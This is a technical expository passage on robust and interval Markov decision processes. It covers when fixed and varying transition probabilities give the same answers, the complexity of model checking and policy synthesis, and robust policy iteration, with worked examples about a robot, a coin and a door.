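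The set also needs a short description, and the same set can have both long and short ones. An $L_1$ ball around an estimate $\hat{p}$ requires that $\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i| \le \delta$. Written with inequalities on the probabilities alone, it takes one inequality for every combination of signs, which makes 1,048,576 of them for 20 successors. Asadi and colleagues instead introduce an extra variable $y_i$ for each successor and require

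$$y_i \ge p_i - \hat{p}_i, \qquad y_i \ge \hat{p}_i - p_i, \qquad \sum_i y_i \le \delta.$$

This describes the same ball with 41 inequalities, plus the usual conditions that make $p$ a distribution. In the flow program, every constraint stays linear if we multiply both the probabilities and the extra variables by the visit count.

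## Does it matter whether the unknown probabilities are fixed once or can change at every step?

It makes no difference to the worst-case probability of eventually reaching a goal, or to the worst-case discounted reward, provided that the policy is memoryless, the uncertainty set is rectangular and a worst-case choice of probabilities exists. It does matter for requirements that refer to the same state more than once. For some of these, checking takes polynomial time if the probabilities can change at every step and is coNP-hard if they are fixed.

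### Two readings of an interval chain

Fixing a memoryless policy in an interval MDP leaves an *interval Markov chain*, in which only the transition probabilities are undetermined. Under the *fixed reading*, this is a family of ordinary Markov chains, and nature picks one before the first step and keeps to it. Under the *varying reading*, nature picks a new distribution within the intervals at every visit to a state, and its pick may depend on the history so far. Sen and colleagues called these readings "uncertain Markov chains" and "interval Markov decision processes", respectively. Other papers call them "once-and-for-all" and "at-every-step".

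Sen and colleagues illustrate the choice with a channel that sometimes loses messages. The fixed reading fits if the loss rate is unknown but constant because it depends on which medium is installed, while the varying reading fits if the rate depends on changing, poorly understood conditions. Similarly, the robot's door may have a hinge of unknown but constant stiffness, or it may stand in a draught that changes between pushes.

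Nature can make the same choice each time, so the varying reading allows everything the fixed reading allows. The worst case for a single probability is therefore at least as bad under the varying reading as under the fixed one.

### Why the readings agree on reachability and discounted reward

For reachability, it doesn't matter whether the probabilities are fixed or can vary, as Chen and colleagues proved in 2013. If they can vary, nature's problem of choosing them at each step is itself an MDP, so some memoryless rule is optimal. Such a rule assigns one allowed distribution to each state, so it is also a valid choice when the probabilities are fixed. The polynomial-time linear programs for reachability are therefore correct in both cases.

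The robot's door shows why changing the probabilities gains nature nothing. Let $p_t$ be the probability of getting through on push $t$ and $r_t$ the probability of having to try again. The worst case with constant probabilities was $v = 5/6$, and every allowed pair satisfies $p + r v \ge v$, with equality at $p = 0.75$ and $r = 0.10$. Applying this inequality to each of the first $n$ pushes gives

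$$\Pr(\text{through within } n \text{ pushes}) + r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n\, v \;\ge\; v.$$

Each $r_t$ is at most 0.15, so the product tends to 0 as $n$ grows. The robot gets through with probability at least 5/6, however nature varies the transition probabilities. For discounted reward, the remaining term tends to 0 because of the factor $\gamma^n$, and the rest of the argument is the same.

Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017), in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*, proved the agreement for a looser varying reading, in which the true chain may also split one state of the model into several or merge several into one. For any such chain, they construct two chains in the fixed family, one whose reachability probability is no higher and one whose reachability probability is no lower. The result also holds for interval chains whose bounds contain parameters.

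### Formulas that ask about the same state twice

*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) is a formal language for stating requirements with a probability threshold, such as "the next state is safe with probability at least 0.99". Its formulas can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", and they can be nested, as in "with probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches a state from which it jams with probability at most 0.01".

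Suppose the next step from a state is a coin flip that lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The formula "the next flip is heads with probability at least 0.5, or it is tails with probability at least 0.5" is true under the fixed reading, because every coin has one side with probability at least 0.5. It is false under the varying reading, because each probability requirement is checked against its own worst case. The requirement for heads fails when heads has probability 0.4, and the requirement for tails fails when heads has probability 0.6.

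Nesting one probability requirement inside another has the same effect. Suppose that heads leads back to the coin, and that the first half of the formula becomes "with probability at least 0.5, the next flip is heads and leads back to a state where heads has probability at least 0.5". A coin that favours heads satisfies both the outer and inner requirements, so the formula is still true for every fixed coin. If the probability can change at every flip, the inner requirement fails, and so the formula is false.

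The original formula concerns a single flip, and no single distribution makes both of its halves fail. The disagreement there comes from how PCTL handles nature's choices, not from the coin's probabilities changing between flips. A stricter semantics would make nature commit to one strategy for the whole formula, but Chen and colleagues point out that the problem then becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every instance.

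The varying reading can also be less cautious than the fixed one. If a coin's probability of heads could be 0.4 or 0.6, the formula "it is not the case that heads has probability at least 0.5" is true under the varying reading, because the requirement inside it fails at 0.4. Under the fixed reading the formula is not guaranteed, because a coin with heads probability 0.6 violates it. When a formula consists only of "at least" requirements joined by "and" and "or", its truth under the varying reading implies its truth under the fixed one, but negation can break this implication.

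### Why PCTL is hard when the probabilities are fixed

If the probabilities can change at every step, an algorithm can evaluate a PCTL formula from the inside out. It finds the states that satisfy the innermost requirement, labels them, and moves outward, solving one reachability problem for each requirement. This method fails if the probabilities are fixed once, because all the requirements must then refer to the same unknown chain.

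Sen and colleagues therefore write the question as one system of polynomial constraints. It has a variable $p_{s,s'}$ for each transition probability, a variable $x_s$ for each state's probability of success, and further variables that record which parts of the formula hold in which states. The equation $x_s = \sum_{s'} p_{s,s'}\,x_{s'}$ multiplies two unknowns, so the system is not linear. To exclude the false solutions that arise when a state only returns to itself, they add a discounted copy of the equations, which has exactly one solution, and require $x_s$ to be 0 exactly where the copy is 0. The formula holds for the whole family if no solution satisfies its negation, and an algorithm can decide this in PSPACE.

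*Model-Checking ω-Regular Properties of Interval Markov Chains* (Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger, 2008) shows that the problem is hard even when only one state has uncertain transitions. The construction starts from a Boolean formula with $m \ge 2$ variables. The starting state has one transition to a state $s_i$ for each variable, each with probability in $[1/m^3, 1/m]$, and one more transition that takes the remaining probability. The construction then replaces each variable in the formula with the requirement "the next state is $s_i$ with probability more than $1/(2m)$".

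With three variables, the threshold is 1/6. Nature can make a variable true by setting its transition probability to 1/4 and false by setting it to 1/6. To make only the first variable true, nature uses 1/4, 1/6 and 1/6, which leaves 5/12 for the remaining transition. Every combination of truth values corresponds to such a chain. The PCTL formula therefore holds in all chains exactly when the Boolean formula is always true, and in some chain exactly when the Boolean formula can be made true. Deciding whether all chains satisfy the PCTL formula is thus coNP-hard, and deciding whether some chain does is NP-hard. All the lower bounds are positive, so the hardness holds even for graph-preserving sets.

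### Comparing sums of square roots

Chen and colleagues found a further obstacle under the fixed reading, the *square-root-sum problem*, which asks whether $\sqrt{x_1} + \dots + \sqrt{x_n} \le y$ for given integers. The two sides can be so close that nobody knows whether polynomially many digits always suffice to tell them apart. The problem is in PSPACE, and Chen and colleagues say that whether it is in NP has been an open question since 1976.

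Their reduction makes a formula force an unknown probability to equal a square root. For each $x_i$, the chain has three unknown transition probabilities $a_i$, $b_i$ and $d_i$. The probability of taking two of these transitions in succession is the product of their probabilities, so PCTL can require

$$a_i b_i = b_i d_i = d_i a_i = \frac{x_i}{q^2}, \qquad q = y + \sum_i x_i.$$

The only solution whose values are all probabilities is $a_i = b_i = d_i = \sqrt{x_i}/q$. From the starting state, the chain moves on with probabilities $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and otherwise moves to a separate state $u$. It therefore moves to $u$ with probability at least $1 - y/q$ exactly when $\sum_i \sqrt{x_i} \le y$.

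For example, to test whether $\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{3} \le 3$, we set $q = 3 + 2 + 3 = 8$. The products must be 2/64 and 3/64, so $a_1 \approx 0.177$ and $a_2 \approx 0.217$. This leaves about 0.607 for $u$, which is below the threshold of $1 - 3/8 = 0.625$, so no chain satisfies the formula. The construction depends on the probabilities being fixed once, because each unknown appears in two of the product requirements and must have the same value in both.

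### Requirements on whole runs

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes single runs, as in "every request is eventually followed by an answer", and the verification question is how likely a run is to satisfy the description. Fixed and changing probabilities can give different answers here even with one uncertain state and one probability threshold. Suppose a single state repeatedly flips the coin from the earlier example, and the requirement is that the first flip land heads and the second tails. If the coin's bias is fixed, both flips share one unknown and the worst-case probability is 0.24. It falls to 0.16 if the bias may change between flips, because each flip then has its own unknown.

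Algorithms for LTL translate the formula into an automaton that tracks the relevant part of the past, then pair each state of the chain with each state of the automaton. The coin's state therefore has several copies, such as one for "no flip yet" and another for "heads so far". An interval algorithm on this product allows the probabilities to differ between copies, which is correct if they can change at every step but wrong if they are fixed once. A policy with memory has the same effect because it also splits states into copies.

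In 2008, Chatterjee and colleagues handled the case where the probabilities are fixed once by adding constraints that force all copies of a state to use the same distribution. Their algorithm needs space polynomial in the size of the chain but time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because it uses deterministic automata. Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell (2013), in *LTL Model Checking of Interval Markov Chains*, instead used *unambiguous* automata, which can be nondeterministic but accept each run in at most one way. These need only exponentially many states, which lowered the bound to EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. They also proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, and PSPACE-complete if the number of unknown probabilities is constant.

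Besides the formula's length, the polynomials that requirements can encode also make the problem hard. For a coin with heads probability $x$, the pattern "heads, heads, tails" has probability $x^2(1-x)$, and a requirement that allows several patterns adds up such terms. With one coin per variable, Benedikt and colleagues could express any polynomial, up to scaling, as the probability that a run satisfies a requirement. Finding the best probabilities is then as hard as maximizing a polynomial. They also give a practical method that repeatedly raises the probability of transitions that occur often in successful runs. It converges, but not always to the optimum, so it can show that a probability is achievable but cannot prove an upper limit.

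### How the bounds improved

Between the PCTL results of 2006 and 2013, Chatterjee and colleagues introduced ω-PCTL, which adds requirements about what happens infinitely often. For the case where probabilities can change at every step, they lowered the upper bound from PSPACE to coNP. If a formula fails, a short description of nature's strategy proves it, because the strategy only needs to randomise uniformly over a few vertices in each state. In 2013 Chen and colleagues lowered the upper bound for PCTL to P by applying their polynomial-time reachability algorithm at each level of the formula.

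| Requirement | Probabilities fixed once | Nature picks at every visit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 2013: P-complete | 2013: P-complete |
| PCTL | 2006: in PSPACE, NP-hard and coNP-hard; 2013: square-root-sum-hard | 2006: in PSPACE, P-hard; 2008: in coNP; 2013: P-complete |
| ω-PCTL | 2008: in PSPACE; hardness as for PCTL | 2008: in coNP; 2013: P-complete for a fixed formula |
| LTL | 2008: doubly exponential time; 2013: in EXPSPACE, PSPACE-hard | 2008: in coNP for a fixed formula, doubly exponential in its length |

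Chen and colleagues state the ω-PCTL result without a written proof and without requiring the formula to be fixed. Unless P equals NP, the result holds only for a fixed formula, because a long ω-PCTL formula can encode any Boolean formula. In a chain where nature can move freely between all states, "visit $s_i$ infinitely often" can be true or false independently for each $i$, so these statements can serve as the Boolean variables. For LTL under the varying reading, the 2026 algorithm for parity objectives improves the complexity in the size of the chain from coNP to polynomial time.

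### When an interval excludes its endpoints

The agreement on reachability also requires nature to have an optimal choice, which may not exist when the intervals are *open*. The open interval $(0,1)$, for example, contains every probability between 0 and 1 except the endpoints. It describes a radio link that certainly works sometimes, but how often is unknown.

In *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains*, Sproston considers a sender that retries until a message gets through, where each attempt succeeds with a probability in $(0,1)$. If the success probability is a constant $\lambda$, the chance that the first $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-\lambda)^k$, which tends to 0 as $k$ grows, so the message gets through with probability 1 for every allowed $\lambda$. If the interval included 0, the worst-case probability would drop from 1 to 0, because the message never gets through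 when $\lambda = 0$.

If the probabilities can change at every step, nature can make each attempt less likely to succeed than the last. If attempt $i$ succeeds with probability $1/2^i$, the overall chance of success is about 0.71. If nature starts the sequence at $1/2^{11}$, the chance is below 0.001. Nature can bring the chance arbitrarily close to 0, but not to 0 itself. Nature needs unlimited memory to lower the chance this way, since the message gets through with probability 1 under any finite-memory strategy.

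Whether the goal is reached with probability 1 in every case therefore depends on the reading. Sproston proves that the two readings agree on the other three questions of this kind, namely whether the probability is 1 in some case, 0 in every case or 0 in some case. All four questions can be answered in polynomial time under both readings.

With fixed probabilities, whether a reachability probability is exactly 0 or 1 depends only on which transitions have positive probability. An algorithm therefore only needs to determine which sets of transitions can be the positive ones. The upper bounds of the transitions in such a set must sum to at least 1, and all other transitions must be allowed to have probability 0. For example, two transitions with upper bounds 0.8 and 0.2 can be the only positive ones if both intervals include their upper bounds. If we lower 0.8 to 0.7, their probabilities sum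 to at most 0.9, so a third transition must be positive. There may be exponentially many such sets, but Sproston's algorithms avoid listing them by working directly on the intervals. The varying reading needs a separate algorithm, which accounts for fading probabilities, only for the one question on which the two readings differ.

### Changing probabilities in robust MDPs

For general uncertainty sets and discounted reward, Grand-Clément's 2026 notes distinguish three versions of the model in which transition probabilities can change at every step. Nature may pick the next probabilities after seeing both the current state and the agent's action, after seeing only the state, or without seeing either.

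If nature picks new probabilities at every step after seeing the state and the action, a memoryless policy has the same worst case as under fixed probabilities from the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains the original one. If nature sees only the state, the same holds with the smallest s-rectangular set. In both versions, links between the probabilities at different states therefore do not improve the worst case. For the coin whose bias is shared by two states, the interval model's worst case is too pessimistic if the bias is constant, but exact if the bias can change at every step.

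If the set is s-rectangular, nature gains nothing from seeing the state before it picks. For other sets, the problem changes if nature must pick before seeing the state, but nature can still do more damage than with fixed probabilities. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a process moves between two states and earns a reward of 1 each time it stays in the same state. Nature chooses the probability $\lambda$ of moving to the first state next, which must be the same from both states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, any constant $\lambda$ gives a discounted reward of at least 4.98 from the first state, because the process sometimes stays put. If $\lambda$ can change, nature can alternate between 0 and 1 so that the process switches state at every step and earns nothing.

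In that example, the current state is always known because every move is certain. In general, nature has to choose based on a probability distribution over the possible current states. Its problem then resembles a *partially observable* MDP, in which the decision-maker observes the state only indirectly. The Bellman equation is then defined over all such distributions instead of a finite list of states.

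The timing also affects which policies the agent needs. When nature picks after seeing the current state, with or without the action, some memoryless policy is always optimal, because past outcomes need not carry any information about the next transition. When the probabilities are fixed once, a policy can sometimes do better by learning from what it has observed. When nature picks before seeing the state, the best memoryless policy can be suboptimal. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the best memoryless policy guarantees 3/10, while a policy that randomises differently in the first step guarantees 5/16.

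## How hard is it to find a policy with a worst-case guarantee?

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a policy with a worst-case guarantee, even if the uncertainty consists only of independent intervals. Such an algorithm would also solve parity games in polynomial time, which is a long-standing open problem. For discounted reward, however, robust policy iteration finds an optimal policy in polynomial time if the discount factor is a fixed constant. Three papers from 2026 show that, for the most common uncertainty sets, the number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have. All of these results assume (s,a)-rectangular sets, in which nature chooses separately for every state and action.

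### Why the linear program for a fixed policy is not enough

For robust synthesis, the robust Bellman equation contains both the agent's maximum and nature's minimum:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

It still has exactly one solution, and some memoryless policy without randomisation achieves it.

With one optimiser, we can replace the equation with linear inequalities. The value of a state must be at most what each of nature's options gives if only nature chooses, and at least what each action gives if only the agent chooses. In both cases all the inequalities must hold together, as a linear program requires.

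With two optimisers, neither direction of the inequality gives a linear program. Suppose the agent can move from a state with value $v$ to either of two states with values $x$ and $y$. The condition $v \le \max(x,y)$ holds when at least one of $v \le x$ and $v \le y$ does. It is true at $v=1$, $x=1$, $y=0$ and at $v=1$, $x=0$, $y=1$, but false halfway between them, at $v=1$, $x=y=0.5$. In a linear program, every point between two feasible points is also feasible, so no linear program in these three variables can express the condition. Nature's minimum causes the same problem when the inequality is reversed.

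*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) notes that we could write one linear program per policy. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. A model with 100 states and four actions in each has $4^{100}$ policies, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$.

### Interval MDPs contain two-player games

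In a *turn-based stochastic game*, each state belongs to one of two players or to chance, and its owner decides where the game moves next. One player maximises the value and the other minimises it. Any such game can be written as an interval MDP:

- In the maximising player's states, the agent has one action per move, and each action leads to its successor with probability exactly 1.
- In the minimising player's states, the agent has a single action, and every possible successor has the interval $[0,1]$.
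- In chance states, the agent has a single action, and the intervals have width zero.

Suppose a robot chooses one of two warehouse aisles, and a forklift driver then chooses which of that aisle's two exits stays open. The exits of the first aisle lead to the goal with probability 0.9 and 0.6, and those of the second with probability 0.8 and 0.7. In the interval MDP, each aisle is a state with the interval $[0,1]$ on both exits. If nature opens each exit of the second aisle with probability 0.5, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.75, but if nature always opens the worse exit, that probability falls to 0.7. Randomising never helps nature, because an average is never below its smallest term. The interval MDP therefore has the same value as the game between robot and driver, and the robot should take the second aisle, which guarantees 0.7 instead of 0.6.

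Suilen and Pérez use this construction for games without chance and combine it with a known translation from parity games. In a *parity game*, two players move a token around a finite graph forever. The first player wins if the path satisfies a parity objective, meaning that the largest colour it visits infinitely often is even.

The translation, which Jurdziński published in 1998, turns colours into rewards. With $n$ states, a state of colour $c$ gets the reward $(-n)^c$, which is positive for even colours and negative for odd ones. The largest colour on a cycle outweighs all the others. With 10 states, for example, one visit to a state of colour 3 gives a reward of −1,000, while the other nine states on the cycle give at most 100 each if their colours are smaller. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the rewards from the cycle that repeats forever also outweigh all earlier rewards,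 so the first player wins exactly when the discounted value is at least 0. The rewards and the discount factor need only polynomially many digits.

Deciding whether a policy can guarantee a given discounted reward is therefore at least as hard as solving parity games. The construction requires discount factors extremely close to 1, so the hardness result does not carry over to a fixed discount factor.

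### The problem lies in both NP and coNP

Suilen and Pérez also prove that the threshold question for discounted reward is in NP if linear inequalities describe the uncertainty sets. A memoryless policy that meets the threshold is a short proof of a yes-answer. Such a policy takes 200 bits to write down for the model with 100 states and four actions, and the linear program for evaluating a fixed policy checks it in polynomial time.

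The problem is also in coNP if the input lists the vertices of every uncertainty set. The model is then a finite game, and nature has an optimal strategy that picks one vertex for each state and action. Fixing these choices leaves an ordinary MDP. To prove that every policy fails, an algorithm can compute the best value of this MDP and confirm that it is below the threshold.

This argument does not need the list of vertices. Each vertex of a polytope has polynomially many digits, so we can write down only the vertices nature chooses and check that they satisfy the inequalities. In *Quantitative Analysis of $\omega$-Regular Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove membership in both classes for reachability and parity objectives without assuming that the vertices are listed. The same reasoning covers discounted reward, for which Suilen and Pérez state only membership in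 NP.

The problem is in both NP and coNP, so it is unlikely to be NP-hard. If it were, NP and coNP would be equal. Deciding who wins a parity game is also in both classes, and the best known algorithms for it take *quasipolynomial* time, roughly $n^{\log n}$. This grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than $2^n$. Calude and colleagues found the first such algorithm in 2017.

In October 2026, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* extended this kind of bound to *simple stochastic games*, in which chance decides some of the moves and one player tries to reach a target. Its method computes the fixed point of a *contraction*, a function that brings any two points closer together. The right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation is also a contraction, so the method should apply to robust synthesis. However, quasipolynomial time is not polynomial time, and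 Zhong and Ye, writing in the same month, describe finding a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games as an open problem.

### Robust policy iteration

Iyengar introduced robust policy iteration for these models. It starts with any memoryless policy and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the robust value of the current policy in every state.
2. For every state and action, compute the worst-case value of taking that action once and following the current policy afterwards.
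3. In every state, switch to the action with the highest such value. Stop if no action improves on the current policy.

In the example of the robot at the stiff door, the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the door's probabilities can be off by up to 0.05. The robot starts with "always detour", whose value is 0.770. If it instead pushes once and takes the detour only if it has to try again, the worst-case probabilities are 0.75 for getting through and 0.10 for a retry. This gives $0.75 + 0.10 \times 0.9 \times 0.770 \approx 0.819$, so the robot switches to "always push", which has a robust value of 0.824. The detour still gives only 0.770, so the algorithm stops.

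The bound on the number of rounds comes from an argument that Ye made for ordinary MDPs in 2011 and that Zhong and Ye adapt to robust ones. The *gap* of an action is the value that the agent loses by taking it once and playing optimally afterwards, against nature's worst choices. For the detour, the gap is $0.824 - 0.770 \approx 0.055$ (using unrounded values).

Suppose the worst action in the current policy has gap $g$. Any policy that uses this action falls short of the optimum by at least $g$ in some state. The current policy never falls short by more than $g/(1-\gamma)$, because it loses at most $g$ per step and later losses are discounted. Each round multiplies the largest shortfall by at most $\gamma$. Let $T$ be the smallest whole number with $\gamma^T < (1-\gamma)/2$. After $T$ rounds, the largest shortfall is below $g/2$, so neither the policy at that point nor any later one uses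 the action.

The algorithm therefore permanently eliminates at least one suboptimal action every $T$ rounds. If the model has $n$ states and $k$ state-action pairs in total, at most $k-n$ actions are suboptimal, because every state has at least one optimal action. The algorithm therefore takes at most $(k-n)T$ rounds. For 100 states with four actions each, the bound is $300T$ rounds.

| Discount factor | Rounds $T$ to eliminate an action | Maximum number of updates |
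|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 8,700 |
| 0.99 | 528 | 158,400 |
| 0.999 | 7,598 | 2,279,400 |

For a fixed discount factor, $T$ is a constant and the number of updates is at most proportional to the number of state-action pairs. Suilen and Pérez evaluate each policy with their linear program, so the method takes polynomial time for any uncertainty set described by linear inequalities. Their bound on the number of rounds is also polynomial, but it is larger than the one above by more than a factor of $n$.

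If the discount factor is part of the input, each 9 appended to a value such as 0.99 adds one digit to the input but multiplies the bound by more than ten. Zhong and Ye cite results from 2012 and 2026 showing that policy iteration can need exponentially many rounds even on ordinary MDPs, so this growth is not just a weakness of the proof. Ordinary MDPs can instead be solved by linear programming, which takes polynomial time for any discount factor, but nobody has found a comparable linear program for robust synthesis.

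### Strongly polynomial algorithms for common uncertainty sets

Robust policy iteration with a linear program in each round is polynomial, but it is not known to be strongly polynomial because no strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming is known. The 2026 results replace the linear program with a second policy iteration, which evaluates each of the agent's policies by holding it fixed while nature improves its choices. Each inner round solves a system of linear equations to find the values under nature's current distributions, then computes nature's best reply to those values in every state. For intervals, the sorting procedure finds that reply.

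We cannot bound the inner rounds by counting eliminated options, as we did for the agent, because nature may have exponentially many vertices. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trace an error in the earlier literature to this number of vertices. Behzadian and colleagues stated in 2021 that a polynomial bound followed from a theorem about games, but the known reduction to games adds one action per vertex, so the game can be exponentially large.

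Asadi and colleagues gave the first strongly polynomial bound for $L_\infty$ balls, which allow every probability in a distribution to deviate from its estimate by up to the same amount. Their proof tracks how much probability nature still has to move between successors. These amounts are sums and differences of a small set of numbers. Exponentially many such combinations exist, but their leading binary digits can occupy only a few positions. As the error shrinks, the leading digit has to keep moving to lower positions, and it soon runs out of them. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, later proved a stronger version of the underlying theorem.

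A second paper from the same group, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, extended the result to $L_1$ balls, which limit the sum of the errors. It proved a bound of order $n^3 \log^2 n$ on inner rounds for both $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ balls, improving on the earlier $n^4 \log^2 n$ for $L_\infty$ balls. It also showed that the bound on the agent's updates holds for any compact uncertainty set, so the only remaining difficulty is evaluating a fixed policy.

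In October 2026 Zhong and Ye covered general intervals, whose widths may differ from one transition to the next. Their proof uses the fact that nature's best reply depends only on the order of the successors' values. If the current values put all states in the correct order, the next inner round finds the exact answer. Otherwise, let $\Delta$ be the largest true difference in value between two states that the current values rank wrongly or as equal. The error after the next round is at most $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, and $\Delta$ shrinks by more than half every $T$ rounds.

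$\Delta$ is also always a difference between two of the $n$ true values, and these differences have only a few orders of magnitude. For example, the values 0, 1, 10 and 100 have the six differences 1, 9, 10, 90, 99 and 100. Grouping these by the largest power of two that does not exceed them gives three groups, $\{1\}$, $\{9, 10\}$ and $\{90, 99, 100\}$. In general there are at most $2n-3$ groups, so with 100 states the 4,950 differences fall into at most 197 groups. Since $\Delta$ falls into a lower group every $T$ rounds, about $2nT$ inner rounds are enough.

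Two other kinds of set need a longer argument. In a *weighted $L_1$ ball*, errors in some probabilities count more toward the limit on total error than errors in others. In a *Wasserstein ball*, moving probability from one successor to another counts more the farther apart they are. Such a ball can model a slipping robot that is more likely to land one cell away from the expected place than on the far side of the building. The table shows how the number of arithmetic operations and comparisons grows at a fixed discount factor.

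| Uncertainty set | Bound from Asadi and colleagues' results | Bound from Zhong and Ye |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ balls | $k\,(n^6 \log^2 n + kn)$ | $(k-n+1)(n^4 + kn)$ |
| General intervals | none | $(k-n+1)(n^4 + kn)$ |
| Weighted $L_1$ and Wasserstein balls | none | $(k-n+1)(n^7 + kn \log n)$ |

Not every natural set allows such a result. An $L_2$ ball limits the square root of the sum of squared errors. If a state has three successors with values 1, 0.5 and 0, and a ball of radius $\delta$ does not touch the boundary of the allowed distributions, the worst distribution in the ball lowers the average by exactly $\delta\sqrt{0.5}$. Values across the model can then involve sums of many square roots. Asadi and colleagues prove that, for every integer $p \ge 2$, even checking a fixed policy with $L_p$ balls is at least as hard as comparing a sum of $p$-th roots with a given integer,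 and that this check is in ETR. For $p=2$, the comparison is the square-root-sum problem, which is not known to be in NP.

A strongly polynomial algorithm for robust MDPs with general polytopes would also give one for linear programming. Whether linear programming has such an algorithm is on Smale's 1998 list of mathematical problems for the next century. Zhong and Ye show the connection by turning an arbitrary linear program into a robust MDP with one state, one action and a discount factor of 1/2. The action always returns to the same state. Nature chooses a feasible point of the linear program, and the reward is half the objective's value at that point. Since $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 2$, the robust value equals the minimum of the linear program.

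### A single linear program for robust synthesis

Zhong and Ye also prove that a single linear program can represent the whole synthesis problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik found convex formulations in 2025, but only for an approximate version of robust MDPs, which left open whether an exact convex formulation exists.

Instead of describing the optimal value directly, the new program describes the entire run of robust policy iteration. It contains a copy of the variables for each round, up to the number of rounds after which the policy is certain to be optimal. Each copy has four parts:

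- A policy-evaluation program, in which duality replaces nature's minimum by linear constraints. The constraints for actions that the policy does not choose are so loose that they have no effect.
- Variables for the highest value that any action achieves in each state.
- Variables that equal 1 for the best actions and 0 for the others. This works because two different action values always differ by at least some tiny amount $\varepsilon$, which we can compute from the input.
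- The policy for the next round, which may use only actions marked with 1.

The copies must be solved in order, because each policy depends on the values from the previous round. The program enforces this through its objective, which sums the goals of all the steps with weights that decrease so steeply that no gain in later steps can make up for missing an earlier goal. An optimal solution therefore carries out the rounds in order, and its last copy contains the robust value and an optimal policy. Together, the optimal solutions give every optimal memoryless policy, including randomised ones.

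At a fixed discount factor, the program has polynomial size but is far too large for practical use. In the earlier example with 100 states, four actions in each and a discount factor of 0.9, using an interval for each of the 100 possible successors gives a program with 11,601 copies, and the bound in the proof allows about 4.2 billion variables. Running policy iteration directly is much simpler. The construction's value is theoretical, since any advance in linear programming now carries over to robust MDPs.

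The number of copies grows with $T$, and hence exponentially with the number of digits in the discount factor. Zhong and Ye show that if we could remove this dependence and build a polynomial-size program in polynomial time for every discount factor, we could solve parity games in polynomial time, which would be a breakthrough. They also show that no linear program with rational coefficients can compute the optimal value for s-rectangular sets in general, because that value can be irrational.

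### Reaching a goal with certainty

For reachability without discounting, one important question is easy even with two optimisers: can the agent reach the goal with probability 1, whatever nature does? Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of $\omega$-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, answer it with an algorithm that needs to know only which transitions each side can force to have positive probability. It repeats the following steps:

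1. Find the set $B$ of states from which the agent cannot guarantee any positive probability of reaching the goal.
2. Find all states from which nature can reach $B$ with positive probability, whatever the agent does.
3. Remove these states, along with every action that could lead to them, and start again. Stop when $B$ is empty.

One of their examples shows why the steps must be repeated. Three rooms lie in a row, followed by a dead end. In each room, the agent can step forward, which leads to the goal or to the next place in the row, each with probability close to 1/2. In the first two rooms, it can also wait. The first pass removes the dead end and the third room, where the only action may lead to the dead end. The second room remains because the agent can avoid the danger by waiting. But stepping forward is now forbidden there, and an agent that waits forever never reaches the goal, so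 the second pass removes this room too. The third pass removes the first room.

When the algorithm stops, the agent can guarantee some positive probability $m$ of reaching the goal from every remaining state. If an attempt fails, the agent is still in one of these states and can try again. The probability that $j$ attempts all fail is at most $(1-m)^j$, which tends to 0 as $j$ grows. The argument requires compact sets, because with open intervals nature could make each attempt less likely to succeed than the last.

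The algorithm makes at most roughly $n^3$ queries about what each side can force, and each query takes polynomial time when the uncertainty sets are polytopes or $L_p$ balls. For parity objectives with $d$ colours, a simple recursive version needs up to about $n^{d+2}$ queries, and a refined version needs a quasipolynomial number, $n^{O(\log d)}$.

Asadi and colleagues tested their reachability algorithm on grids of up to 80 by 80 cells, where a robot slips on ice and must avoid holes, and on 24 models with up to 10,000 states from a public benchmark collection. With a limit of 60 seconds, it solved 426 of 432 instances. The comparison method, which translates the model into a game and computes exact long-run averages, cannot handle the third of the instances that used $L_2$ balls. It solved 81 of the remaining 288, while the new algorithm solved 283 of them. On instances that both solved,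 the new algorithm took about 0.1 seconds on average and the older one more than 6. Part of this advantage arises because the new algorithm only decides whether a probability equals 1, which requires less computation than finding an exact value.

For parity objectives, the simple algorithm solved all 135 instances, on grids of up to 50 by 50 cells. The refined algorithm solved only 120, despite its better worst-case bound.

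### Exact probabilities without a discount factor

If the agent cannot reach the goal with certainty, we need the highest probability it can guarantee. In August 2026, *Quantitative Analysis of $\omega$-Regular Robust MDPs* gave a policy iteration algorithm that computes this probability exactly for reachability and parity objectives. Each round evaluates the current policy with the flow program and then searches for actions with a higher worst-case value, as in the discounted case.

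Without discounting, however, this search can get stuck. Suppose a robot has to return to its charger again and again, but its current policy is to wait forever in the corridor next to the charger. Under this policy, the probability of success is 0 from the corridor and also 0 from the charger, because the robot goes back to the corridor and stays there. Moving to the charger therefore brings no improvement in a single step, although a robot that kept moving back and forth would succeed with certainty.

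The algorithm solves this problem with a second kind of improvement. It groups the states that have the same value and considers only actions that preserve this value in the worst case. It then applies the probability-1 algorithm for parity objectives to each group. If some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1 as long as nature keeps the agent inside the group, the algorithm switches to that policy. Nature could let the agent leave instead, but any exit it can then choose leads to a higher value on average.

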